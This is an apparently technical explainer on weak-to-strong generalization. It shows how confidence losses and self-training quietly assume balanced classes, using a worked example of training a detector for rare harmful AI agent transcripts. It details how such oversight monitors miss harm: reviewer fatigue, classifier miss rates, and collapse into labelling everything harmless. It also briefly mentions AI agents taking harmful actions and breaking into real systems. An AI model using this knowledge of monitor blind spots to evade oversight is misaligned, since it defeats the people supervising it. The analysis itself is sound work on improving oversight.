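# Class-balance assumptions in confidence losses and self-training for AI oversight

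## Background: learning from an imperfect supervisor when one class is rare

A classifier is a model that sorts examples into classes, and it normally learns from correctly labelled examples. For some tasks, nobody can supply enough correct labels. Researchers can instead use a weak supervisor, a person or smaller model whose labels are better than chance but contain errors. They train a more capable model, the student, on those labels and hope it will outperform the supervisor, an outcome called weak-to-strong generalization. In AI safety, the task is often to detect harmful behaviour by AI systems. Harmful behaviour is then the positive class, and its true share of the data, the prevalence (written π), is usually small. Many methods that help a student outperform its supervisor assume, explicitly or implicitly, that the positive class has a particular share, often one half.

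### Why the labels come from a weaker supervisor

AI companies shape a chatbot's behaviour largely by having people rate its responses and reinforcing the ones they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, argues that it will work poorly once models do things people cannot evaluate. One of its examples is an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code, which no human reviewer could reliably judge safe or unsafe to run.

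Reviewers already miss a great deal under much easier conditions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, a coding agent (a language model that carries out tasks by running commands) that asks the user for permission as it goes. Once in each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers got worse with repetition, catching about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for switching its classifier on by default, and the testers had no projects of their own at stake, so the exact figure may not carry over to working developers. Still, these results make it hard to expect clean training labels from human approvals.

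### The stand-in experiment

To study the problem with models that already existed, Burns and colleagues put a small model in the human's place. They fine-tuned a small language model on true labels (fine-tuning is further training on a specific task) and had it label fresh examples. Then they fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. Finally they fine-tuned the same large model on true labels, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, compares the three results:

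PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and a model trained on true labels 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as the model trained on true labels.

When GPT-4 learned from a GPT-2-level model, it typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. On reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot responses people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. Adding an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards confidence, raised recovery on language tasks to nearly 80%. Class balance matters a lot when interpreting that figure, because Burns and colleagues turned all 22 language tasks into two-way classification and roughly balanced the classes, so a method that assumed half positives would have been close to the truth.

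With unlimited data, a student that fits the weak labels perfectly would copy every mistake its supervisor makes, and the PGR would be zero. The student might still beat its supervisor if, as a large model, it already represents the relevant concept from its earlier training, because the labels would then only have to identify that concept. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) supports a version of this argument in a simple nonlinear model, where the student takes easy features from the teacher and hard ones from its own pre-training. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) found that in another simplified network the student's error can scale as the square of the teacher's, so that a tenfold reduction in the teacher's error reduces the student's a hundredfold.

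How much a student gains depends on the kind of error its supervisor makes as well as the amount. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) proved that a linear student trained with squared loss inherits the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent and filters out the rest. In their example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but one set leaves the student with an error of 3 and the other with 6.

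Recent experiments have had very uneven results. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported that two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23, while nine AI agents working in parallel for five days reached 0.97. When the team applied one of the agents' better ideas to a production model, the gain was half a point, within the noise. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to judge which weak labels are reliable, then trained students on only the most trustworthy ones. On general-knowledge questions, these students were statistically indistinguishable from students trained on true labels in five of eight comparisons, and better in a sixth.

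This newer work also uses balanced classes. The coding test of Wen and colleagues has equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty, a sensible precaution against models that guess from difficulty alone. But one of the methods their agents found also balances the classes in the training examples it selects. This step is harmless on a balanced benchmark, but it would still select equal numbers from each class if someone applied the method to rare misbehaviour.

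### Labels and losses

Write f(x) for the student's predicted probability that example x is positive, and y for the label it trains on. The usual training loss is cross-entropy:

loss = −[ y log f(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − f(x)) ]

If the label is 1, the cross-entropy loss is 0.11 for a prediction of 0.9 and 2.30 for a prediction of 0.1, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. A hard label is 0 or 1, while a soft label is a probability such as 0.7. With a soft label of 0.7, the loss is lowest when the prediction f(x) is also 0.7. Similarly, if seven of ten examples that the student cannot distinguish are labeled 1, its average loss is lowest when it predicts 0.7 for all ten.

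The supervisor's label is the weak label, f_w(x), and can be hard or soft. A pseudo-label is a model's own prediction, reused as a target for its training. Usage varies, though. *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which combines several weak models into one better supervisor, uses the word for that supervisor's labels. The
distinction matters because a supervisor's errors stay fixed during training, while a model that trains on its own errors can reinforce them. A pseudo-label is often hardened, meaning that a threshold has turned the predicted probability into 0 or 1. With a threshold of 0.5, a prediction of 0.7 becomes 1.

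### A running example

Suppose a company has 10,000 transcripts, each the record of one session by an AI agent, and 100 of them contain harmful behaviour. The prevalence is π = 1%. A weak supervisor reads them all, with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 565 | 9,435 | 10,000 |

The true-positive rate, the share of harmful transcripts that the supervisor flags, is 70%. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless ones it flags, is 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are right: 70 of 565, or 12.4%. The supervisor's rate μ_w, the average of its labels, follows from the first two and the prevalence:

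μ_w = 0.70 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0565

Most of that 5.65% comes from the second term, the false alarms. Accuracy is a poor guide here because the supervisor is right on 94.75% of transcripts, while one that flagged nothing would be right on 99%.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a similar pattern in a real detector. The full classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary agent actions (its false-positive rate) and missed 17% of real dangerous ones (a true-positive rate of 83%). The miss rate is based on only 52 actions, because collecting one requires an agent to try something dangerous in a real session and someone to catch and label it. With about nine misses out of 52, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

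A prevalence of 1% is too high for the most serious behaviour. In a September 2026 assessment of incidents in which its models broke into real systems, Anthropic described a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a second scan of those found four incidents, all already known, and nothing else as severe. By contrast, among manually approved Claude Code sessions that a safety system had flagged for review, Anthropic found that 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for. Prevalence therefore depends on where the transcripts come from and how serious an action must be to count as harmful.

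Suppose that, before any training on weak labels, the student can already give each transcript a suspicion score. The scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for harmless transcripts and on 2 for harmful ones. The standard measure of such a ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a random harmful transcript scores above a random harmless one. A harmful transcript's score minus a harmless one's has mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC is about 0.92, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below 2/√2. This level is realistic, since the reliability scores of Uzunoğlu and colleagues also reached 0.92 on general-knowledge questions.

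The student's score does not outperform the supervisor at every threshold. At a threshold that flags 5% of harmless transcripts, it catches 64 of the 100 harmful ones, while the supervisor catches 70. But the score adds a full ranking of the transcripts and a second opinion, which may be wrong on different transcripts from the supervisor.

AUROC does not depend on the threshold or the size of the predicted probabilities, so halving every prediction leaves it unchanged. But halving would ruin a student's calibration. Of 200 transcripts that a calibrated student gives a probability of 0.2, about 40 are harmful. Uzunoğlu and colleagues' scores were off by an average of 0.03 on general-knowledge questions and 0.14 on one set of mathematics problems.

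The supervisor's excess flags damage the student's calibration. A student trained with cross-entropy alone can lower its loss by shifting all its predictions up or down together until their average matches the average label. Here that average is 5.65%, more than five times the rare class's real share. Li and Cai's result is consistent with this. Any linear student with an adjustable baseline can represent a uniform excess, so it learns it in full, whatever other errors it filters out.

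### Label shift, and the question

Label shift is a change in class shares between two datasets while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. The standard example, from *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018), is a hypothetical pneumonia detector trained on chest X-rays, 0.1% of which come from patients with the disease. By January, the detector finds pneumonia in 5% of patients. The disease has become more common but still affects the lungs in the same way.

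The same evidence then supports a different conclusion. Suppose a certain shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of pneumonia patients and 2% of everyone else. When 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with the shadow has about a 4% chance of having it. When 5% have it, the chance is 68%. A detector that learned its probabilities at the lower rate will greatly underestimate the chance of pneumonia at the higher rate.

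Under label shift, a fixed detector's true-positive and false-positive rates stay the same, because each depends on only one class, but its precision changes. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless transcripts, the supervisor in the running example would still flag 70% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones, but 93% of its flags would be correct instead of 12.4%.

The condition that the distribution within each class stays the same is a strong one for AI agents, because a new model may misbehave in ways the old one never did. Filtering also breaks the condition, because harmless sessions that a safety system has flagged look more suspicious than ordinary harmless sessions. The flagged pool therefore differs from raw traffic in more than its share of harmful sessions.

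Training itself can create a mismatch of this kind. Lipton and colleagues remarked that vision systems are commonly trained on balanced classes, although real tasks rarely have them. Other methods must be given the class prevalence. Wang, Niu and Sugiyama (2026), in *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning*, describe one that learns from pairwise comparisons, and theory shows how an inaccurate prevalence affects its classifier. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studied groups rather than classes and found that the proportions of minority groups in the data affect how much the student gains from weak-to-strong training.

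In the running example, a transcript with a score of 2, the average for harmful ones, is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to occur among harmful transcripts as among harmless ones. At the real prevalence of 1%, it has a 6.9% chance of being harmful. A student that assumes half of all transcripts are harmful would put that chance at 88%.

When a training method assumes a share q but the data contain a share π, the error may leave the student's ranking intact and only misplace the threshold, which someone who knows π can correct after training. But if the wrong share determines which transcripts the student learns from, and with which labels, the ranking itself can suffer, and moving the threshold will not repair it.

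## How the auxiliary confidence loss fixes the share of positives

The auxiliary confidence loss of Burns and colleagues trains the student partly on the weak labels and partly on its own hardened predictions. The hardening threshold moves during training so that exactly half of those predictions are always positive. The assumed share of positives, q, is therefore one half regardless of the data. This was nearly right for the paper's balanced benchmarks, but it is 50 times the true share in the running example.

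### The blended target

The loss has two parts:

loss = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x))

CE is the cross-entropy, and f̂(x) is the student's prediction hardened at a threshold t. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the student's own predictions count. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the two parts add up to a single cross-entropy loss with a blended label:

target = (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂(x)

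In other words, the method is ordinary training on edited labels. If the supervisor's labels are hard and α is 0.75, there are only four possible targets:

| Supervisor's label | Student's prediction above t | Student's prediction below t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Where the student and supervisor disagree, the target falls on the student's side of 0.5. The loss is meant to let a capable student override the supervisor's mistakes, but it also lets the student override correct labels. With α = 0.5, a disagreement gives a target of exactly 0.5, which favours neither.

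Burns and colleagues used a maximum α of 0.75 for their largest students and 0.5 for the others. They raised α linearly from 0 to its maximum over the first 20% of training. A student's early predictions on a new task can be close to arbitrary, and this warm-up gives the student time to learn the task from the weak labels.

Burns and colleagues reset the threshold t for each batch (the group of examples that the student processes before an update) rather than fixing it at 0.5. They used batches of 32 and set t so that exactly 16 predictions exceeded it. This prevents the student from drifting towards assigning every example to one class. They acknowledged that the method builds a prior over the labels into training and is practical only when there are few classes. In a footnote, they added that the choice of one half reflects the class prior, and that with unbalanced classes the share should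 come from the weak model's predictions.

### The average prediction

The effect of q on the student follows from a short calculation. A typical classifier computes a number z(x) for each example, adds a constant b (the bias term), and converts the sum into a probability with the logistic function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)):

f(x) = σ(z(x) + b)

For one example, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to b is f(x) minus the target. Over the whole dataset, the slope is the average prediction minus the average target. Training therefore moves b until the two are equal. The weak labels average μ_w and the hardened predictions average q, so at that point:

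average f(x) = (1 − α) · μ_w + α · q

In the running example μ_w is 5.65%. With α = 0.75 and q = 0.5, the average prediction is

0.25 × 0.0565 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.389

or about 39%, against a prevalence of 1%. With α = 0.5 it is about 28%. Almost all of the excess comes from q. The supervisor's false alarms contribute little more than one percentage point to the 39%.

Lowering the student's b does not change the number of positives. A lower b reduces every prediction but leaves their order unchanged, so the threshold moves down with them and the next batch again has 16 positives. With a fixed threshold, lowering b would reduce the number of positives.

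A student flexible enough to fit its targets would predict at least 0.75 for every transcript above the threshold and at most 0.25 for every transcript below it. Flagging every transcript with a predicted probability above 0.5 would then flag 5,000 of the 10,000. If the student kept the ranking given by its suspicion scores, those 5,000 would include about 98 of the 100 harmful transcripts. The true-positive rate would be about 98%, but precision would be 2%, compared with 12.4% for the supervisor's own flags.

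In practice, training may stop before that point. Burns and colleagues trained for two passes through the data and stopped early based on accuracy on held-out weak labels. In the running example, a student that flags half of the transcripts would agree with the supervisor on only about half of them, while one that flags nothing would agree on 94%. Early stopping would therefore probably select a checkpoint from the warm-up, when α was still small. That would limit the damage, but it would also remove most of any benefit from the confidence loss.

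For the formula to hold exactly, the network also needs a bias term or something that can act as one. The classification layer in the code that Burns and colleagues released has no bias term, but an internal feature that is nearly constant across examples can take its place. Fine-tuning all the layers makes such a feature easier to produce.

### One batch of 32 transcripts

At a prevalence of 1%, a batch of 32 transcripts contains 0.32 harmful ones on average, and about 72% of batches (0.99 to the power of 32) contain none. The loss still gives positive pseudo-labels to 16 transcripts in each of these batches.

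Suppose a batch of 32 transcripts contains no harmful ones, and the supervisor raises two false alarms, both on transcripts that the student ranks in the upper half. With α = 0.75, the target is 1 for those two, 0.75 for the other 14 in the upper half, and 0 for the 16 in the lower half. The average target is 12.5/32, or 39%, which matches the formula.

Now suppose that the student was right to begin with and gave all 32 transcripts a probability of about 1%, with small differences that determine the ranking. On the scale of z(x) + b, the loss pushes each prediction towards its target with a strength equal to the gap between them. This gap is 0.74 upwards for the 14 unflagged transcripts in the upper half and 0.01 downwards for those in the lower half. The loss would therefore push the well-calibrated student strongly away from the correct answer, with almost no push in the other direction.

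In one pass through the data, about 5,000 transcripts receive a positive pseudo-label, and at most 100 of these labels can be correct. Because the threshold depends on the batch, the same transcript can be labeled positive in one batch and negative in the next. A transcript at the 60th percentile of suspicion lands in the upper half of about 87% of random batches and gets a pseudo-label of 0 in the rest.

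### Three versions of the threshold

The released code follows the footnote instead of the main text. It averages the weak labels in each batch and sets the threshold at the matching quantile of the student's predictions. If the weak labels in a batch of 32 transcripts average 0.25, the code labels the 8 that the student rates most suspicious as positive.

With this rule, q equals μ_w, so the formula for the average prediction reduces to μ_w for every α. The average for the student in the running example would be 5.65% instead of 39%. The positive pseudo-labels would also be more accurate, because about 64 of the 565 transcripts with the highest suspicion scores are harmful (11%), compared with 2% of the upper half. The student would still overcount harmful transcripts, as the supervisor does.

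When positives are very rare, rounding adds a further error. PyTorch, the software library behind the code, computes a quantile by interpolating between neighbouring values. The 32 predictions, sorted from most to least suspicious, have 31 gaps between them. A mean weak label of 0.01 puts the threshold 0.31 of the way across the first gap, so the most suspicious transcript counts as positive. A mean of 0.0001 puts the threshold much closer to that transcript's prediction but still below it, so the transcript still counts as positive. For a batch of n examples with distinct predictions and a mean weak label of m, the number of positives is (n − 1) · m, rounded up.

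The code therefore marks at least one transcript in 32 (3.1%) as positive, however small the mean is, unless the mean is exactly zero. In that case, the threshold equals the most suspicious prediction, and the code's strict inequality excludes that prediction. Soft labels practically never average exactly zero, so the minimum applies to practically every batch that uses them.

The rule works better with hard labels. If the supervisor flags k transcripts in a batch, with k between 1 and 31, the rule marks exactly k as positive, though not necessarily the same ones. If the supervisor flags none, as would happen in about 16% of batches in the running example, the rule marks none.

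The minimum matters even if the supervisor's soft labels average 1%, the true share of positives. If no batch had a mean above 1/31, each batch would have one positive, and with α = 0.5 the student's average prediction would be about 2.1%, twice the true share. The minimum is 6.3% for a batch of 16 and 0.8% for a batch of 128. Batch size, usually chosen for memory and speed, therefore also limits how rare the positive class can be.

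The code's warm-up differs from the paper's too. During the first 10% of training, α rises only to 0.05, and then it jumps in a single step to its default maximum of 0.5. According to the accompanying notes, the code is not well tested and does not use exactly the paper's settings, though its developers found qualitatively similar results when the size gap between the models was large.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used another version in its replication. Its software processed one example at a time and combined 32 of them into each update. The median of a single prediction is meaningless as a threshold, so the team used the median of the last 32 predictions. This keeps q near one half, but not exactly there. For example, if all of the student's predictions rise between two updates, more than half of the new ones will exceed the old median.

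The table applies each version to the running example, with the supervisor's hard labels.

| Version | Where the threshold lies | Assumed share q | Largest α | Student's average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper by Burns and colleagues | Median of the batch | 50% | 0.75 or 0.5 | 39% or 28% |
| Code released by Burns and colleagues | Quantile matching the batch's mean weak label | 5.65% | 0.5 | 5.65% |
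| EleutherAI | Median of the last 32 predictions | About 50% | 0.5 | About 28% |

### The product confidence loss

Burns and colleagues also tried a confidence loss with no threshold at all. The product confidence loss multiplies the probabilities that the student and the supervisor give to each class, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

target = f · f_w / (f · f_w + (1 − f)(1 − f_w))

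If the student gives 0.8 and the supervisor 0.6, the target is 0.86, higher than either. Each target depends on one example alone, so the loss does not fix the share of positives in a batch. In preliminary experiments, this loss beat plain cross-entropy on two language tasks but did much worse than the main confidence loss. Replacing the product with a geometric mean did not help. Burns and colleagues still thought the product version might suit tasks in which a model generates text, because it does not need to compare examples within a batch.

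The formula nevertheless contains an assumption of one half. In terms of odds (the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen), the product loss multiplies the student's odds by the supervisor's. Each of these already takes the prevalence into account, so multiplying them counts the prevalence twice. If the two make independent errors within each class, the correct combination is

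combined odds = (student's odds × supervisor's odds) / prior odds

where the prior odds are π/(1 − π). Leaving out the division makes no difference when π is one half, because the prior odds are then 1.

Suppose 1% of transcripts are harmful, and the student and the supervisor each give a transcript a 10% chance of being harmful. Each estimate reflects evidence that raises the odds of harm elevenfold, from 1/99 to 1/9. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, together they imply a probability of 55%. The product loss sets the target at 1.2%, so it trains the student to rate the transcript as barely more likely than average to be harmful, even though both estimates were ten times the average.

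This error is in the opposite direction to the half-batch threshold's. The target exceeds the student's current prediction only when the supervisor's label is above 0.5. If the supervisor is calibrated and harm is rare, that will seldom happen, so the method will push the student's predictions towards zero on nearly every transcript. With hard labels the method has no effect, because multiplying by 0 or 1 and rescaling returns the supervisor's label, and the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy.

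### Evidence from balanced data

The main evidence for the auxiliary confidence loss comes from 2023 language models. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss reached a median PGR of nearly 80% across language tasks, compared with about 25% for plain training. On many of those tasks, the student recovered almost the whole gap. With smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than plain training, and on some datasets it helped little or did harm.

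Burns and colleagues also found signs that the loss works for the intended reason. Students trained with it copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, and in a few of the most successful settings they agreed with the true labels more often than with the weak labels they had trained on. They also overfit less to the weak labels. When the researchers cheated by using true labels to choose the stopping point, plain training gained about 15 percentage points of PGR at the largest gaps, compared with only about 5 for training with the confidence loss. The confidence loss had apparently prevented most of the overfitting that better stopping would avoid.

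However, these datasets were balanced or nearly so, which meant that assuming a share of one half could cause only a small error. For multiple-choice questions, Burns and colleagues kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Whenever one class made up more than 55% of a dataset, they randomly dropped examples from that class until the two were equal. They balanced the test sets too. The real share therefore never differed from q by more than about five percentage points. Even at 55%, with α = 0.75 and a supervisor whose share of positive labels was correct, the formula gives an average prediction of 51.25%, an error of less than four points, compared with 38 points in the running example.

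On balanced data the assumption can also help, because it is true. Suppose that half of the examples are positive but the supervisor labels 70% of them positive. A student trained on the weak labels alone will have an average prediction of 70%. With q = 0.5 and α = 0.75, that average falls to 55%, much closer to the true 50%, while the released code's rule would leave it at 70%. This may be why Burns and colleagues found that the balancing step improved results significantly in a few settings, although its effect in most was small or neutral. In these experiments, the correct class share was available only because the researchers had balanced the data with the true labels.

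Their paper has one finding on unbalanced data, in an appendix on methods that worked less well. The appendix describes simpler confidence losses, which reward the student for moving its probabilities away from 0.5. They observed negative results with confidence losses when the training data were highly imbalanced, and also when they left out the balancing step. They gave no figures and did not say how imbalanced the data were. The finding is consistent with the formula but does not test it, because a simple confidence loss can fail on unbalanced data by pushing every prediction to the same side, even if it assumes no share of positives. An informative experiment would hold the student, the supervisor and α fixed, vary the true share of positives from 50% down to 1%, and compare thresholds based on one half, on μ_w and on the true share.

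EleutherAI's replication gives weaker support for the loss itself. The team used a model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion, on the original language datasets and a few others. After they set aside four datasets on which every model was almost perfect, the confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the remaining 21. The differences were not significant at the usual .05 level in either a one-sided t-test (p = .135) or a Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of the differences (p = .079).

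If each dataset were a coin toss, 16 or more wins out of 21 would happen about 1.3% of the time. The other two tests, which also take the size of each difference into account, gave weaker results, which suggests that many of the 16 wins were small compared with some of the five losses. EleutherAI's team noted that the original experiments also showed little effect at this model size, so the replication does not contradict the large gains for GPT-4.

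The replication also could not have detected an error in the student's average prediction. EleutherAI used AUROC both to compute PGR and to choose stopping points, so a student whose predictions averaged 39% instead of 1% would get the same score if it ranked the examples the same way. Accuracy on a balanced test set has a different flaw, because it favours a student that predicts positive about half the time. Precision on data with the real class share would reveal the error.

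### Class balance in later work

Later papers have mostly reused the loss on balanced data, where setting the share of positives to one half is again correct. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical argument for confident students that does not depend on a particular class share. They bound the student's error by an expression that includes the entropy of its predictions, a measure of how undecided they are, so lower entropy favours a student that outperforms its supervisor. In their experiments, however, they set the threshold so that exactly half of each batch exceeded it, and all of their datasets had balanced classes.

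In Xu and colleagues' 17 comparisons on text and images, the confidence loss was more accurate than plain cross-entropy in 11 and less accurate in six. The largest gain was 1.7 percentage points and the largest drop was 0.4. The comparison somewhat favours the confidence loss, because they reported its best result from several settings of the weight and the warm-up. Their own combination of cross-entropy with reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of label and prediction, usually did better than the confidence loss. It has no term that trains the student on its own hardened predictions, and so no assumed share of positives of this kind.

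Xu and colleagues also described the threshold t as determining whether a prediction gets hardened, which could mislead someone who implements the loss. The original loss hardens every prediction, and t determines whether it becomes 1 or 0. The difference matters for rare classes. If the loss hardened only predictions above the threshold and kept the rest as they were, the confidence term would push half of each batch up and none of it down, so the average prediction would be even higher than the formula gives.

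Balanced data often comes from comparisons. When a model judges which of two chatbot responses is better, the positive class might be "the second one is better". If the order within each pair is random, this is true half the time, however good or bad the responses are. *Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning* (2025) applied a confidence loss to 700,000 pairs of videos, where random ordering would have the same effect. When a model looks for harm in single transcripts, nothing guarantees that half of them are positive.

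Even with pairs, the right threshold depends on the order of the responses. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, tested the loss on pairs of chatbot responses and found a slight improvement. They put the response that people preferred first in each pair, and counted a prediction as correct if it exceeded 0.5. Every pair is therefore a positive example, so the real share is 100%. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would work well, but a threshold at the batch median would train the student to reverse half of the pairs, even though all of them are in the right order. Yao and colleagues wrote the threshold only as t, without giving its value, and the definition in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also leaves it general. A reader who copies either formula still has to choose t, and with it the share of positives.

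Yao and colleagues set α to only 0.2 because their batches were small and they wanted to limit the instability that the confidence term can cause within a single batch. A smaller α also reduces the harm from a wrong share. In the running example, with q still at one half, an α of 0.2 would lower the student's average prediction from 39% to about 15%. But an α this small also prevents the student from overruling its supervisor, because a confident disagreement moves a hard weak label of 0 only to 0.2, which still marks the transcript as probably harmless.

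## What happens when a confidence loss has no balance term

The half-batch threshold does damage when positives are rare, but without it a student can bring the confidence part of its loss to zero by putting every example in the same class. If harmful transcripts are rare, training tends to push the student towards calling everything harmless. Burns and colleagues got negative results from simpler confidence losses when they left the balancing out. Two older methods show how this collapse into one class happens, because neither constrains the share of examples in each class.

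### Entropy minimization and pseudo-labelling

Both methods come from semi-supervised learning, in which a model trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. In 2004, Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, added a penalty for undecided predictions on the unlabelled examples:

loss = cross-entropy on labelled examples + λ · sum of H(f(x)) over unlabelled examples

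H(f) = −[ f log f + (1 − f) log(1 − f) ]

H, the entropy of the prediction, is 0.69 when f is 0.5 and falls to 0 when f is 0 or 1. λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty rests on the assumption that the classes barely overlap. If so, few examples are truly ambiguous, and the boundary between the classes should run through a region with few examples.

In their simulations, which drew the two classes with equal probability, the penalty cut the average error of a simple classifier from 14.9% to 14.1%. The same classifier averaged 10.4% error with every example labelled. A further test, on photographs of seven facial expressions, also used balanced classes.

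Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, replaced the entropy penalty with hardened pseudo-labels for the unlabelled examples. With two classes:

loss = CE(f(x), y) on labelled examples + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x)) on unlabelled examples

Without a balance term, the hardening threshold for f̂(x) is fixed at 0.5. Lee kept α at zero early in training, then gradually raised it to 3. With 600 labelled images of handwritten digits, split equally among the digits, the error fell from 8.57% to 5.03%.

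Lee called the two methods equivalent, which is true of their goal but not of how they get there. The pseudo-label loss for one example is minus the logarithm of f or 1 − f, whichever is larger, so it also reaches zero at full certainty. The gradients are different, though. Write u for z(x) + b, the log-odds of the prediction. The slope of each loss with respect to u is:

entropy: −f(1 − f) · u

pseudo-label: f − f̂

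Training moves u in the direction opposite to the slope, with these strengths:

| Prediction f(x) | Push from entropy | Push from pseudo-label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 down | 0.01 down |
| 0.1 | 0.20 down | 0.10 down |
| 0.4 | 0.10 down | 0.40 down |
| 0.6 | 0.10 up | 0.40 up |
| 0.9 | 0.20 up | 0.10 up |

Entropy minimization does not move a prediction of exactly 0.5 and acts most strongly on predictions that already lean one way. Pseudo-labelling acts most strongly near 0.5, where the label is least reliable. Both methods push predictions away from 0.5, and the push depends only on the current prediction.

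### Why one class is a perfect solution

If the student predicts 0 for every unlabelled transcript, every prediction has zero entropy and matches its pseudo-label exactly, so both confidence losses are at their minimum. The same is true if it predicts 1 for every transcript, or makes any other fully confident assignment. The correct assignment also minimises both losses, but they don't favour it over the others.

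The one-class solutions are easier to reach than the others because the student only has to move b, the constant it adds to every example, far enough in one direction. It doesn't have to learn anything about the transcripts.

The class shares then decide which way training pushes b. As with the auxiliary confidence loss, the slope of the pseudo-label loss with respect to b is the average prediction minus the average target. Suppose the student in the running example is perfectly calibrated at the true prevalence of 1%. Its predictions average 1%, but only about 15 of the 10,000 transcripts get a probability above 0.5, so its pseudo-labels average 0.15%. The slope is positive, so training lowers b and pushes the student's average prediction below the true 1%. If half the transcripts were harmful, the predictions and the pseudo-labels would both average 50%, and there would be no push on b.

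### Three rounds of self-labelling

A simplified version of self-training shows how large the drift can get. The student starts with the correct prevalence, labels each transcript with its most probable class, re-estimates the prevalence from those labels, and repeats the last two steps.

A transcript with suspicion score s is e^(2s − 2) times as likely to occur among harmful transcripts as among harmless ones. Multiplying this by the prior odds gives the odds that the transcript is harmful. The student labels it harmful when those odds exceed 1, which happens when the score is above

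threshold = 1 + ½ · log((1 − p) / p)

where p is the student's current estimate of the prevalence. The expected counts, rounded to whole transcripts, are:

| Round | Estimated prevalence | Threshold | Harmful transcripts found (of 100) | Harmless transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3.3 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.15% | 4.3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.013% | 5.5 | 0 | 0 |

After the third round, the student labels everything harmless and cannot recover, because an estimated prevalence of zero rules out any further positive labels.

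Hardening probabilities into labels causes the damage. In the first round, 90 of the harmful transcripts get a probability below one half, so each counts as zero. If the student had averaged its probabilities instead of counting its labels, its estimate would have stayed at exactly 1%.

This example changes only the prevalence estimate between rounds and keeps the suspicion scores fixed. Real training gradually changes both. The example also omits the supervisor's labels, which push the estimate in the opposite direction.

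How much the supervisor helps depends on α. Suppose the student trains on the blended target of Burns and colleagues, but with the threshold fixed at 0.5, and already labels every transcript harmless. With α = 0.75, a transcript that the supervisor flags gets a target of 0.25, and an unflagged one gets 0. A student that fits these targets never predicts more than 0.25, so its hardened predictions stay at zero and the collapse persists. With α below 0.5, flagged transcripts get targets above 0.5, which can move the student out of the collapse if it can tell them apart from the others.

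The average prediction does not reveal the collapse here. With α = 0.75, the collapsed student's average is a quarter of the supervisor's 5.65%, or 1.4%. This is close to the true 1% only because the supervisor's false alarms offset the missing positives.

### Confidence cut-offs

As a precaution, many methods train only on pseudo-labels to which the student assigns a probability above a fixed cut-off, such as 0.95. This excludes many wrong labels, but it excludes far more of the rare class than of the common one.

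At a prevalence of 1%, the prior odds against harm are 99 to 1, and a probability of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 in favour. To get a confident "harmful" label, a transcript therefore needs evidence that is at least 99 × 19 = 1,881 times as likely under harm as under no harm. A transcript can get a confident "harmless" label even if its evidence favours harm by a factor of up to 99/19, or about 5.

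With the student's scores, about 9,607 of the 10,000 transcripts get a confident "harmless" label, and 43 of those are harmful. The expected number of harmful transcripts with a confident "harmful" label is 0.3. In a pool of a million transcripts, the cut-off would give that label to about 28 of the 10,000 harmful ones.

Those 28 would come with only about one harmless transcript. If the student is calibrated, meaning its probabilities are accurate, at least 95% of the transcripts it rates above 0.95 must be harmful, however rare harm is. The positive pseudo-labels have high precision but very low recall (the true-positive rate). An engineer who checked only the accuracy of the selected labels would find nothing wrong, because the "harmless" labels are also 99.6% correct.

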